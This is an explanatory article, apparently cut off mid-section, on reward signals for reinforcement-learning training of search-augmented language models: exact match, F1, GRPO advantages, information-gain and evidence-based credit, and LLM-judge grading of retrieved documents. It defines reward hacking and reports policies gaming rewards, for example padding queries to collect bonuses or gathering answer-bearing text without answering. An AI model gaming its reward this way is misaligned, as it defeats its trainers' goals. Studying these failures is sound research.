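# Reward signals for training search-augmented language models

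## How a language model is trained to search

A search-augmented language model consults a search engine or a document database while it answers a question. Developers increasingly train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a question has one known answer, a short program can compute the reward by checking the model's answer against it. Otherwise, developers usually use a second language model, called an LLM judge, which may grade the documents the model found, the searches it ran, the report it wrote or the way it used its sources.

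### From a single retrieval to a search agent

Without search, a language model answers from its parameters, the numerical weights set in training, which hold no facts newer than the training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) presents retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that connects a model to an outside source. A retriever converts the question into a vector and picks the best-matching passages from 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. A generator, a model with 400 million parameters, then writes an answer using those passages. The system gave the reference answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. Operators can also update the system's information by replacing the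 index of passages, without retraining.

RAG in this form searches once, with the question itself as the query. One search is enough for many questions, but not for an example in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) that asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. Searching with that question finds an article about the perfume, which names Britney Spears, but her birthplace is in a different article. Finding that article takes a second search that uses her name from the first article.

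A search agent gets round this by searching repeatedly. It reasons about what it still needs to know, writes a query, reads the results, and continues until it has enough to answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development from ranked lists that a person had to read, through RAG, to models that decide when, where and how to search. The loop has lengthened quickly. Search-R1, built by Jin and colleagues, allowed four actions per question. *Harness-1* (2026) gives its agent up to 40 turns and eight tools, including an exact-text search and a claim checker.

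Developers first built such agents by prompting a model with instructions for a search routine, or by fine-tuning it on recorded examples of good searching. Jin and colleagues object that prompted models often struggle with tasks unlike those in their original training, and that good recordings are hard to obtain in quantity. Ordinary training also sends an error signal backwards through every calculation that produced the output, and that signal cannot pass through a search engine to reach the query. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished attempt.

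### One training step of Search-R1

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and each complete attempt at a question a "rollout". In Search-R1, the policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. The search engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article.

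Each step begins with a question placed inside a fixed instruction. The instruction requires the policy to reason between one pair of tags whenever it receives new information, put a query between search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between answer tags. It does not specify how or how often to search. The policy then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a closing search tag appears, the software halts generation, sends the query to the search engine, pastes the top three passages into the text between information tags, and resumes generation. If the policy produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence prompting it to rethink. The rollout ends when the policy gives an answer or has taken four actions.

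On the perfume question, a trained policy first reasoned that it had to identify the singer. It searched for information on the Curious fragrance and retrieved passages that named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found a biography that listed McComb, Mississippi. Finally, it searched for McComb's location before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A model that Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

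To compute the reward, a program extracts the text between the answer tags and compares it with the question's reference answer. This rule, called exact match, gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The program checks nothing else in the rollout. Jin and colleagues gave no extra reward for correct formatting because the policy already used the tags well. They also chose not to train a neural network as the scorer. They argued that language models are sensitive to the specific form of a reward in large-scale training, and that retraining a scorer adds computation and complexity.

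Finally, the algorithm uses the reward to compute an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. It raises the probability of the policy's tokens where the advantage is positive and lowers it where the advantage is negative. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than 20% in one step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then generates rollouts for the next batch. Search-R1 ran 500 such steps, after which the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the RAG baseline by a relative 41%.

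### Why the loss skips the retrieved text

The policy wrote only the reasoning, the queries and the answer in the rollout. Wikipedia's editors wrote the passages, and the search engine picked them. If the update covered the whole text, a successful rollout would make the policy more likely to produce the Spears biography word for word, and a failed one would make it less likely to produce passages that may have been accurate. *R-Search* (2025), which presents a related system, describes the harm as noise in the gradient (the direction in which the update moves the model) and a mismatch with the training objective.

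The remedy is to mask the retrieved tokens out of the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Each token is marked 1 if the policy generated it and 0 if it came from the search engine, and the loss is averaged over only the tokens marked 1. The retrieved passages remain in the policy's context and influence every token after them, but the policy is not trained to reproduce them. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to the drift penalty as well. *R-Search* also excludes retrieved passages from the loss, but includes the evidence that the policy generates from them.

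Jin and colleagues compared models trained with and without the mask. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets with the mask and 0.343 without it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with it and 0.262 without. The larger model did better with the mask on all seven sets. The smaller one did slightly better without it on two sets where it answered few questions either way, so the averages are safer to rely on than the paper's claim that the masked version is consistently better.

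In long searches, the loss mask covers most of the text. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that search results make up over 85% of the content tokens in its agents' contexts, so the reward would train the model on less than 15% of them. (The title refers to a different kind of masking, which removes old results from the model's context.) Recent systems such as *PiCA* (2026) still use the loss mask.

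### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

By default Search-R1 estimated the advantage with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that an unfinished rollout will earn. The critic is typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, saved that expense with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same question several times and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. For G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

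A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When there is one reward per rollout, every token that the policy wrote in rollout i receives the same A_i.

If only the first of four rollouts on the perfume question ends with the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout then gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The formula doesn't specify whether to use this population standard deviation or the sample version, which divides by three instead of four and gives 1.5 and −0.5.

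Either way, the four advantages add up to zero, and the one success has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as each failure's. With three right answers and one wrong, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction of correct rollouts, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls q. A correct rollout gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare results, such as a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one.

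A group in which every rollout scores the same provides no signal, because each reward equals the mean. If a question is too hard for the current policy, four failed rollouts don't change the policy, even if one of them came close. DAPO, a later variant that Lin and colleagues describe, filters out questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong and samples others to replace them. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the rewards, which causes difficulty when designers add small bonuses to the main score.

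GRPO often runs with far more samples per question than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others for the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples for each mathematics problem, while the GRPO version of Search-R1 drew five. That version learned faster than the PPO version, which had to warm up its critic first, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO remained stable. Jin and colleagues preferred PPO for that reason.

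### What a reward can inspect

Exact match is an outcome reward, so it scores only the final answer and applies that score to every step of the rollout. Under GRPO, the third search in the perfume example would get the same credit as the second, although the second had already found the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification. It may have been, but an outcome reward cannot distinguish a useful check from a wasted query. Similarly, if a rollout fails because the model misreads the results of two good queries, the queries lose credit along with the misreading.

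A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one search query. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, a scoring model rates each step, and the algorithm normalises those ratings across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones. Steps in the same rollout can then receive different credit, provided that the scoring model can evaluate unfinished work. According to *AutoSearch* (2026), researchers have turned to process rewards for search agents because outcome rewards are sparse, which leaves agents struggling on complex tasks.

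Both kinds of reward assume that someone can say what a good result is. Finding a birthplace is a verifiable task, because a program can compare the answer with a stored one. Writing a literature review is a non-verifiable task, because there is no reference review to match. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree at every stage.

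In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe two further difficulties: people seldom specify everything they want from a long answer, and a grader often needs current outside information to assess one. They also argue that training on short, checkable questions does not carry over to realistic long-form tasks. Their results are consistent with this claim but do not prove it. A 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged 14.9 on four long-form benchmarks, compared with 36.5 for Qwen3-8B with plain RAG, but Qwen3 is a newer model, which alone could explain much of the gap.

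Whatever the task, the reward is a proxy for a quality that its designers care about, and training optimises the proxy. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes "poor" precise by requiring that the optimised policy earn less true reward than a base policy.

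A designer can attach the reward to any of four things, all present in the perfume rollout. One is the answer, which a program can compare with "McComb, Mississippi". Another is the documents, which a judge can check for the facts that the question requires. The reward can also score individual steps, so the third search might receive a lower reward than the second. Finally, it can depend on whether the answer rests on the biography that the search returned or on something the model had already memorized. A correct answer doesn't show which of these happened, since the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues was right on 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

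## Rewards that need a known answer

Many questions used to train search agents come with a reference answer. Developers can compare this answer with the policy's final answer or look for it in the documents the policy retrieved. They can also measure how much those documents raise the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer.

### Three ways to score a final answer

Before checking for an exact match, a program lowercases both answers and removes punctuation and articles. A match with any accepted form of the reference answer counts. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the fraction of the policy's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the fraction of the reference answer's words that the policy produced:

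F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Alternatively, developers can show an LLM judge the question, the known answer and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts the policy's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the policy answers the perfume question with "McComb, a city in Mississippi", and the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". Exact match gives 0 because the strings differ. After normalisation the policy's answer has four words, including both words of the reference answer, so P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A competent judge would give 1. The table adds three more answers to the same question.

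| Policy's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| McComb, a city in Mississippi | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| She was born in the city of McComb | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 gives the wrong city more credit than the correct sentence above it. A judge model can avoid that error, but it adds a model call for every rollout and makes mistakes of its own. It still needs the reference answer, so it is a more tolerant version of the same check.

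### What exact match achieved in Search-R1

Jin and colleagues trained a working search agent using exact match, the strictest of these scores. At 7 billion parameters, the agent averaged 0.431 on exact match, 41% higher than RAG's 0.304, although it had trained on only two of the seven question sets. The gains over RAG were largest on questions that need several articles. The score rose from 0.058 to 0.196 on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, and from 0.208 to 0.432 on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions. On TriviaQA, where one search is usually enough, it rose only from 0.585 to 0.638.

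The RAG baseline used a model with no further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of repeated searching from that of training on similar questions. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, it averaged 0.276, which suggests that access to search accounts for much of the improvement. They did not compare exact match with another reward, so the results don't show that it is the best one.

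The results for their smallest model give some reason for doubt. After training, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 0.049 on MuSiQue and 0.088 on Bamboogle, barely above RAG's 0.047 and 0.080. A version that had already learned to follow instructions scored 0.103 and 0.264. The base model may have done worse because it answered these questions correctly too rarely for the reward to reinforce anything.

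### Changing only the shape of the reward

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue using GRPO with five rollouts per question. The first reward was exact match, the second was F1, and the third was F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that shared no words with the reference. They kept everything else the same and trained with each reward on three random seeds.

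The untrained model averaged 0.092 exact match on the seven question sets. At its best checkpoint within the first 180 steps, the version trained on exact match averaged 0.271, compared with 0.305 for the version trained on F1 and 0.307 for the version trained on F1 with the floor. It scored lowest of the three trained versions with every seed, even though they were evaluated on exact match.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that GRPO is responsible. A small model rarely produces an exact match, so all five rollouts often score 0 and the group provides no training signal, whereas F1 can still score a nearly correct answer above a completely wrong one. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not test this explanation.

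On the multi-step question sets, the model trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of its rollouts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was slightly more accurate than the other two. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns the same 0 as running out of tokens, so training does less to encourage the model to stop and answer. Under F1, a finished answer usually has some chance of partial credit.

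The evidence is suggestive but weak. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last with all three seeds one time in 27, and some reward would do so one time in nine. The team also used the test questions to choose each run's best checkpoint, which inflates every score. The team says only the third seed's gap, 6.9 points between exact match and F1, is clearly larger than this inflation. When training with that seed continued to step 310, the exact-match model's score rose from 0.249 to 0.318, so training with exact match may just be slower.

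Earlier experiments also disagree. Jayadas and colleagues cite one at 7 billion parameters in which F1 did better, and another at 3 billion and above in which F1 did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers. They could not identify what triggers that collapse. With one seed, their floor produced the highest training reward of the three versions but the lowest rate of exact matches in training, because it rewarded well-formed wrong answers.

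### What a score for the answer leaves out

An outcome reward gives every step the same credit. If a policy runs three useless searches for the price of a perfume and then correctly gives Britney Spears's birthplace from memory, GRPO can reinforce the searches along with the answer.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. The question is who directed the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1994. One rollout searched for that year's winner and retrieved a passage naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis. It then ran a second search, read about the film's producer and gave her name as the answer. Another rollout searched for "best picture movies", found nothing specific and answered Steven Spielberg. A reward based only on the answer is the same for both rollouts.

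In this case all five rollouts in the group failed, so every advantage was zero and the useful first search had no effect on the policy. Such groups are common early in training, and they occur on the questions the policy most needs to learn from. Liang and colleagues report that every rollout scored zero on about 58% of the questions in the batch at the first step and still on 10% at step 200.

### Training the search before the answer

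Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined whether rewarding the answer also teaches a model to search well. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with exact match as the reward, then checked the rollouts for three faults: answering without searching, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or empty query. At 3 billion parameters, 23% of rollouts had at least one fault. Faulty rollouts retrieved a passage containing the reference answer 43% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest.

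This difference does not show that the faults caused the failures, since a hard question can lead a model both to repeat itself and to find nothing. Two-thirds of the failed retrievals at 3 billion parameters, and four-fifths at 7 billion, also had no visible fault. The paper's retrieval figures are consistent with each other. It reports a wider gap in exact match, 20% against 52%, but those figures imply an overall score of about 44%, and the paper gives 36% for what appears to be the same agent.

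Wang and colleagues then split training into two stages, a method they call DeSA. In the first stage, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, regardless of the answer it gives. In the second stage, exact match is the only reward. At 3 billion parameters, the share of faulty rollouts fell to 7%, and average exact match was 0.363, compared with 0.336 for Search-R1. At 7 billion, DeSA scored 0.418 and Search-R1 scored 0.396.

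DeSA's improvement at 3 billion parameters depends heavily on Bamboogle, a test with only 125 questions. Its 11.5-point gain there, about 14 questions, accounts for more than half of the difference in the average across the seven test sets. DeSA scored lower than Search-R1 on Natural Questions.

Separating the stages seems to help. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of the two rewards from the start, it reached 0.350. Subtracting 0.2 for faulty searches in the first stage also made the final result worse, at 0.347. But the first stage must be short. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while the retrieval score kept rising, because the policy was learning to collect text containing the answer at the expense of answering. The team switches stages just before this drop.

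### Comparing the documents with the reference answer

DeSA's first-stage reward takes the least computation of any way to grade documents, since it needs only a text search. But a passage can easily satisfy it by accident. For the question "Which river is longer, the Nile or the Danube?", any passage about the Nile contains the answer, even if it doesn't give a length. DeSA also pools everything that a rollout retrieved, so the reward doesn't show which query found the answer. Testing each search separately would introduce a different error. The first search in the perfume example would earn nothing, because the article on the Curious fragrance doesn't mention McComb, even though the second search depended on the first.

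StepSearch, a 2025 system described by Liang and colleagues, avoids this problem by using questions that come with a list of the documents needed to answer them. It uses TF-IDF, a word-matching score that gives rare words more weight, to measure how well the retrieved text covers those documents. It also uses search keywords for sub-questions that GPT-4o generated. If the list for the perfume question included the fragrance article, the first search would earn credit for finding it.

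In the comparison that Liang and colleagues compiled, a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with StepSearch scored 0.181 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.066 for its Search-R1 counterpart. However, only StepSearch had trained on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA results are more informative because Search-R1 had the advantage of training on that dataset, yet StepSearch still scored higher, 0.329 to 0.297. The two systems also used different optimisers, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. StepSearch's main drawback is that it needs the list of documents, which most collections of questions and answers lack.

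*R-Search* measures whether the policy's evidence lets another model answer the question. Before answering, the policy copies out the relevant passages as evidence. A frozen model from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B, then generates its own answer given only the question and this evidence, and the F1 score of that answer is the evidence reward. Using a different family reduces the influence of the policy's own biases. However, the reward formula doesn't check that the evidence the policy writes matches the retrieved text, so a policy that had memorised the answer could insert it and still be rewarded. Llama may also have memorised the answer, in which case poor evidence would score well.

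### Deriving information gain

Liang and colleagues built IG-Search around a more direct measure of what a search contributed, which they call information gain. It starts from the probability that the policy would generate the reference answer, given everything in its context. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens L makes long and short answers comparable. For a context C and a reference answer a* with tokens a*_1 to a*_L, the score is

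s(C) = (1/L) × Σ log p(a*_k | C, a*_1, …, a*_(k−1))

A high score does not show that the search helped, since the policy may have known the answer beforehand. Liang and colleagues therefore estimate what the score would have been after a useless search. They keep the context up to that search, including its query, but replace the retrieved documents, and the policy's summary of them, with documents and a summary from an unrelated question in the same batch. After doing this three times and averaging, they define the information gain of search t as

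IG_t = s(C_real) − mean of s(C_random)

Suppose the reference answer is a single token, with a probability of 0.40 after the retrieved passages and 0.10 after each set of random ones. The information gain is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which equals ln(0.40/0.10) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Only the ratio matters, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 would give the same result. If the random passages led to a higher probability than the retrieved ones, the gain would be negative. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a log-likelihood ratio, not information gain in Shannon's sense.

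Random documents were a better baseline than no documents. Removing the documents also shortens the context, which changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the documents' content. The trained model averaged 0.430 exact match with random documents as the baseline and 0.403 with an empty baseline, the same as without information gain.

### From information gain to a training signal

The algorithm adds the gain to the advantage of the tokens in the search query, and to no others:

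advantage of a query token = A_i + 0.3 × IG_t / (number of tokens in the query)

Here A_i is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage, which IG-Search computes from the F1 of the final answer plus a check for whether the policy's summaries contain the reference answer. For a query of eight tokens and a gain of 1.39, the bonus is 0.3 × 1.39 / 8 = 0.05 per token. If all five rollouts fail and every A_i is zero, only this bonus distinguishes the useful query from the others.

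In a mixed group the bonus has much less influence. If rewards were 0 or 1 and one rollout in five succeeded, each failed rollout would have an advantage of −0.5. The bonus would raise the useful query's advantage to −0.45, so training would still make that query less likely, but by slightly less. Information gain is therefore a more complete solution for groups in which every rollout fails than for good searches that precede a wrong answer.

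Liang and colleagues adjust the raw values in three ways to prevent failures. They multiply negative gains by 0.1, because at full weight the policy learned to avoid them by searching less. It drifted towards one search per question, and its average score fell to 0.391. They also divide by query length. Without this step, the policy wrote needlessly long queries, which earned the bonus on more tokens, and the score fell to 0.408. Finally, they compress gains above 3.

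Another adjustment sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, because small values often reflect what the model already knows. When the policy searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the retrieved passage mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The probability of the correct year, 1889, was 0.66 with that passage and 0.84 with random ones, so a sensible query had a negative gain. But the cutoff would also discard the gain if 0.40 and 0.10 were the probabilities of a whole three-token answer, because the gain per token would be 1.39 / 3 = 0.46.

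With a 3-billion-parameter model, IG-Search averaged 0.430 exact match, 0.9 points above GiGPO, the best step-level method in the comparison. GiGPO compares what different rollouts do after reaching the same state. It scored 0.641 on Bamboogle against 0.424 for IG-Search, but IG-Search was ahead on all six other datasets, by 4.7 points on average.

A comparison with AutoRefine isolates the effect of the reward better, because IG-Search is essentially AutoRefine with information gain added. Over three seeds, AutoRefine averaged 0.405 and IG-Search 0.430, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.005. IG-Search averaged 1.3 searches on single-step questions, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine. On multi-step questions, IG-Search averaged 2.4. Calculating information gain lengthened each training step by about 6%.

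### Scoring the documents alone

IG-Search measures the answer's probability in a context that includes the policy's own reasoning and summaries, so a policy could in principle raise that probability by writing down a guess, whatever the search returned. Liang and colleagues tried replacing only the documents and leaving the summary in place, so any guess in the summary would affect both sides of the subtraction. The result, 0.428, was almost the same, which suggests guessing in summaries was not a serious problem in their runs.

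*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ECA, that computes the same kind of score from a prompt containing only the question and the documents retrieved so far, without duplicates. Rewording a thought or a query therefore cannot change the score unless it brings in different documents.

ECA also differs in how it credits searches that prepare for later ones. In its better version, ECA-Horizon, each search gets credit for the whole rise in the score from just before that search to the end of the rollout. For example, suppose the per-token probability of "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.10 before any search, still 0.10 after the fragrance article, 0.40 after the Spears biography, and still 0.40 after the third search. The first and second searches each get credit for the full 1.39 rise in the score, and the third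 gets none. If each search were credited only with its immediate effect, the first would get none either.

The algorithm scales these credits and compares them with those of other rollouts for the same question. It gives no positive credit to a search that returned no new documents. It then raises or lowers the advantage of the query and the reasoning before it by at most 0.2. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.35, so here too a good search in a failed rollout becomes less likely, though by a smaller amount.

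The team compared ECA-Horizon with GRPO trained on exact match alone, using the same questions and number of rollouts. ECA-Horizon scored 1.03 points higher at 3 billion parameters (38.22% against 37.19%) and 4.80 points higher at 7 billion (42.62% against 37.82%). The second margin is partly due to a weak baseline, because GRPO improved by only 0.63 points with the larger model. RLOO, which also used only the answer reward, reached 40.56% at 7 billion parameters, 2.06 points behind ECA-Horizon.

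About 40% of the questions in the 3-billion-parameter run had no successful rollouts, but ECA-Horizon still produced a signal in 97.8% of those groups. The 3-billion-parameter model repeated a query in 42% of rollouts after answer-only GRPO and in 25% after ECA-Horizon. Unlike IG-Search, ECA-Horizon didn't teach the model when to stop searching, since the trained policies used all three permitted searches on almost every question.

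Having a signal in failed groups was not enough to improve results. When Wang, Wang and colleagues credited only the query, not the reasoning before it, 98% of failed groups still had a signal, but the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 35.27%, below plain GRPO. They argue that the reasoning should share the credit because it determines what the policy searches for. Liang and colleagues found the reverse, with their model scoring 0.430 when the bonus applied to the query alone and 0.422 when it also applied to the reasoning. The two methods differ in too many ways to tell which finding would generalise.

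The gain of 1.03 points at 3 billion parameters is not yet established, because it is smaller than the effect of several such design choices and the paper reports no variation across random seeds. Comparisons with other step-level methods are also uncertain, since GiGPO scored 27.2% on Bamboogle when this team retrained it, while Liang and colleagues list 64.1%.

### Why these rewards stop at questions with known answers

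All of these methods depend on the reference answer. Exact match, F1 and an equivalence judge compare the policy's answer with it, and DeSA searches the passages for it. *R-Search* uses it to grade the second model's answer, and IG-Search and ECA calculate its probability. StepSearch relies on a list of supporting documents, which someone can compile only after deciding on the answer and the facts that establish it.

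Liang and colleagues name this dependence on a reference answer as a limitation of IG-Search and suggest using the answer most rollouts agree on instead. That might work for questions about birthplaces and dates, but it would not work for literature reviews, because no two rollouts will produce the same review.

Writing one reference review for each question would not solve the problem either. A better review with different wording would fail exact match and could score poorly on F1. Information gain averages over every token of the reference text. In a review of several thousand tokens, most of that average would reflect how predictable the phrasing is, and the few tokens that state a finding from a retrieved paper would hardly affect it. ECA has a similar problem even with short answers. It scores only the shortest accepted form of the answer, whose probability may not change when a document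 supplies a necessary intermediate fact.

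## Grading retrieved documents with an LLM judge

When a question has no reference answer, a developer can still check whether the policy found good documents. The policy can retrieve tens of thousands of passages in a single training step, too many for people to read, so developers use an LLM judge. The judge receives a passage with written instructions and returns a grade, and a program converts the grades into a reward.

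The search engine's own passage scores are a weak substitute for an LLM judge's grades. Most retrievers only compare one vector for the query with one for the passage. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *R3-RAG*, point out that a judge processes both texts together, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. Retrievers also tend to have far fewer parameters than language models and cannot reason through a problem in steps.

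### What the judge receives

The simplest judge prompt contains the user's question and a passage. R3-RAG, a search agent with 7 or 8 billion parameters, uses a similar prompt. Its judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, receives the original question and the documents from one search, but not the query that found them. The judge therefore grades the documents against the user's question, whatever the policy searched for.

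An LLM judge can also undervalue documents retrieved in the later steps of a search chain. One of the example questions asks which film's director was born earlier, *The Model Couple* or *Thendral Veesum*. The agent finds that William Klein directed *The Model Couple* and then searches for his date of birth. A biography of Klein that doesn't mention the film will look irrelevant to the question unless the judge model has already learned that he directed it.

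*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge the agent's current query without the original question. The Klein biography would then get a high grade, but so would any passage that answers a misguided query. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find who founded the honky-tonk (a country-music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major film role. The agent guessed that the film was *Get Shorty* and searched for "Get Shorty honky tonk". The film was *Urban Cowboy*, so even a passage that answered this query would have been useless.

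If the prompt includes both the question and the search query, the judge can check whether the query helps answer the question and whether the passage is relevant to the query. Developers can also include passages from earlier searches, which would show the judge why Klein matters and whether a new passage repeats an old one.

Some judges also receive a reference answer. The usual datasets provide one for each question but not for the agent's intermediate queries. Liu and colleagues therefore give a language model the whole rollout and the reference answer to the original question, and prompt it to infer the right answer to each query. If it outputs "not sure", they grade that query's passages without a reference.

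### Scales and written reasons

The judge's scale can be as simple as yes or no. R3-RAG uses grades from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Liu and colleagues use whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their prompt defines five bands:

| Grade | What the passage offers |
|---|---|
| 81–100 | A direct and complete answer to the query |
| 61–80 | Most of the information needed, with minor gaps |
| 41–60 | Material on the topic that covers part of the query |
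| 21–40 | Some of the query's keywords, but a different main topic |
| 0–20 | Nothing useful, or a distraction |

If the judge grades on a coarse scale, many rollouts tie, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. A finer scale breaks ties, but sometimes the differences it adds are only noise. GRPO then amplifies the noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose document grades are the only reward and four rollouts score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones. If the judge would have given the first rollout 0.7 on a second grading, the update has reinforced that rollout because of noise.

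Developers can also ask the judge to explain its grade before giving it. A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation can influence the grade only if it comes first. For the fragrance article in the perfume example, the judge might write that the passage identifies the singer but doesn't include her birthplace, and then choose a middle grade. Developers can also inspect the explanation when a grade looks wrong. But an explanation takes much longer to generate than a single number, and Liu and colleagues prompt the judge for the scores alone, separated by spaces.

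### One passage, two passages or the whole list

Pointwise grading puts one passage in each prompt. The grade doesn't depend on what else the search returned, so grades should be roughly comparable across rollouts. But the judge has nothing to compare the passage with, and it may give the same grade to a person's full biography and to a page that mentions their birthplace in passing.

In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two passages and the judge picks the better one. The judge needs no rating scale, and a passage's share of wins can serve as its grade. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 3 for three passages to 190 for twenty. A share of wins also doesn't measure absolute quality, so if a search returns three useless passages, the least bad one can still win both its comparisons and get the highest possible grade.

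Listwise grading puts all the passages in one prompt. Liu and colleagues give their judge 20 passages at a time and tell it to compare them all before scoring any. They expect this to be more accurate than pointwise grading, an idea they take from research on reordering search results. Their ablations don't include a pointwise version, so their experiments don't test this.

When a judge grades a list of documents together, each grade partly depends on the other documents in the list. The Spears biography might get 95 beside two articles about perfume and 80 beside a longer biography. This isn't a problem for Liu and colleagues, who only need to rank the candidates for one query. It matters more in GRPO, which compares rollouts that retrieved different passages. A developer could grade all the passages that a group of rollouts retrieved for one question as a single list, but with 16 rollouts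 the prompt might contain over a hundred passages.

### Why a relevant passage may not help

Relevance means that a passage is about what was asked, whereas utility means that it helps this particular model reach a correct answer. A passage about Britney Spears's childhood in Kentwood, Louisiana, is relevant to a query about where she comes from, but it could lead the policy to answer that she was born there. A passage that correctly gives McComb as her birthplace has little utility for a policy that has already memorised the answer. The fragrance article has high utility even though it doesn't mention a birthplace, because the next search depends on it.

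A passage can also be relevant but out of date. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for California's minimum wage that returns a 2021 article listing $14 an hour. With a date filter, the same search finds a 2025 government page listing $16. Grading only for relevance would not favor the newer page.

Utility is harder to grade than relevance because it depends on what the policy has memorised and how it will interpret the passage, and the judge has neither piece of information. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues call the grade a utility score, but the criteria cover only whether the passage answers the query. To measure utility itself, they insert each candidate passage into the rollout at the point of the search, let the agent continue to a final answer, and compare that answer with the reference by exact match.

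All 20 candidates for a query share the same earlier steps, which Liu and colleagues argue makes the comparison fair. The comparison is still noisy because later searches can make a rollout succeed after a bad passage or fail after a good one, and their method as described runs only one continuation per passage. It also takes a lot of compute, at 20 continuations per query, and requires a reference answer. For open-ended questions, a relevance grade may be the only signal available.

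### Turning grades into a reward

Suppose two rollouts on the same question each run one search, and a judge grades the three passages each search returns from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (supplies everything needed). Query A returns passages graded 3, 0 and 0, in that order, and query B returns passages graded 2, 2 and 2.

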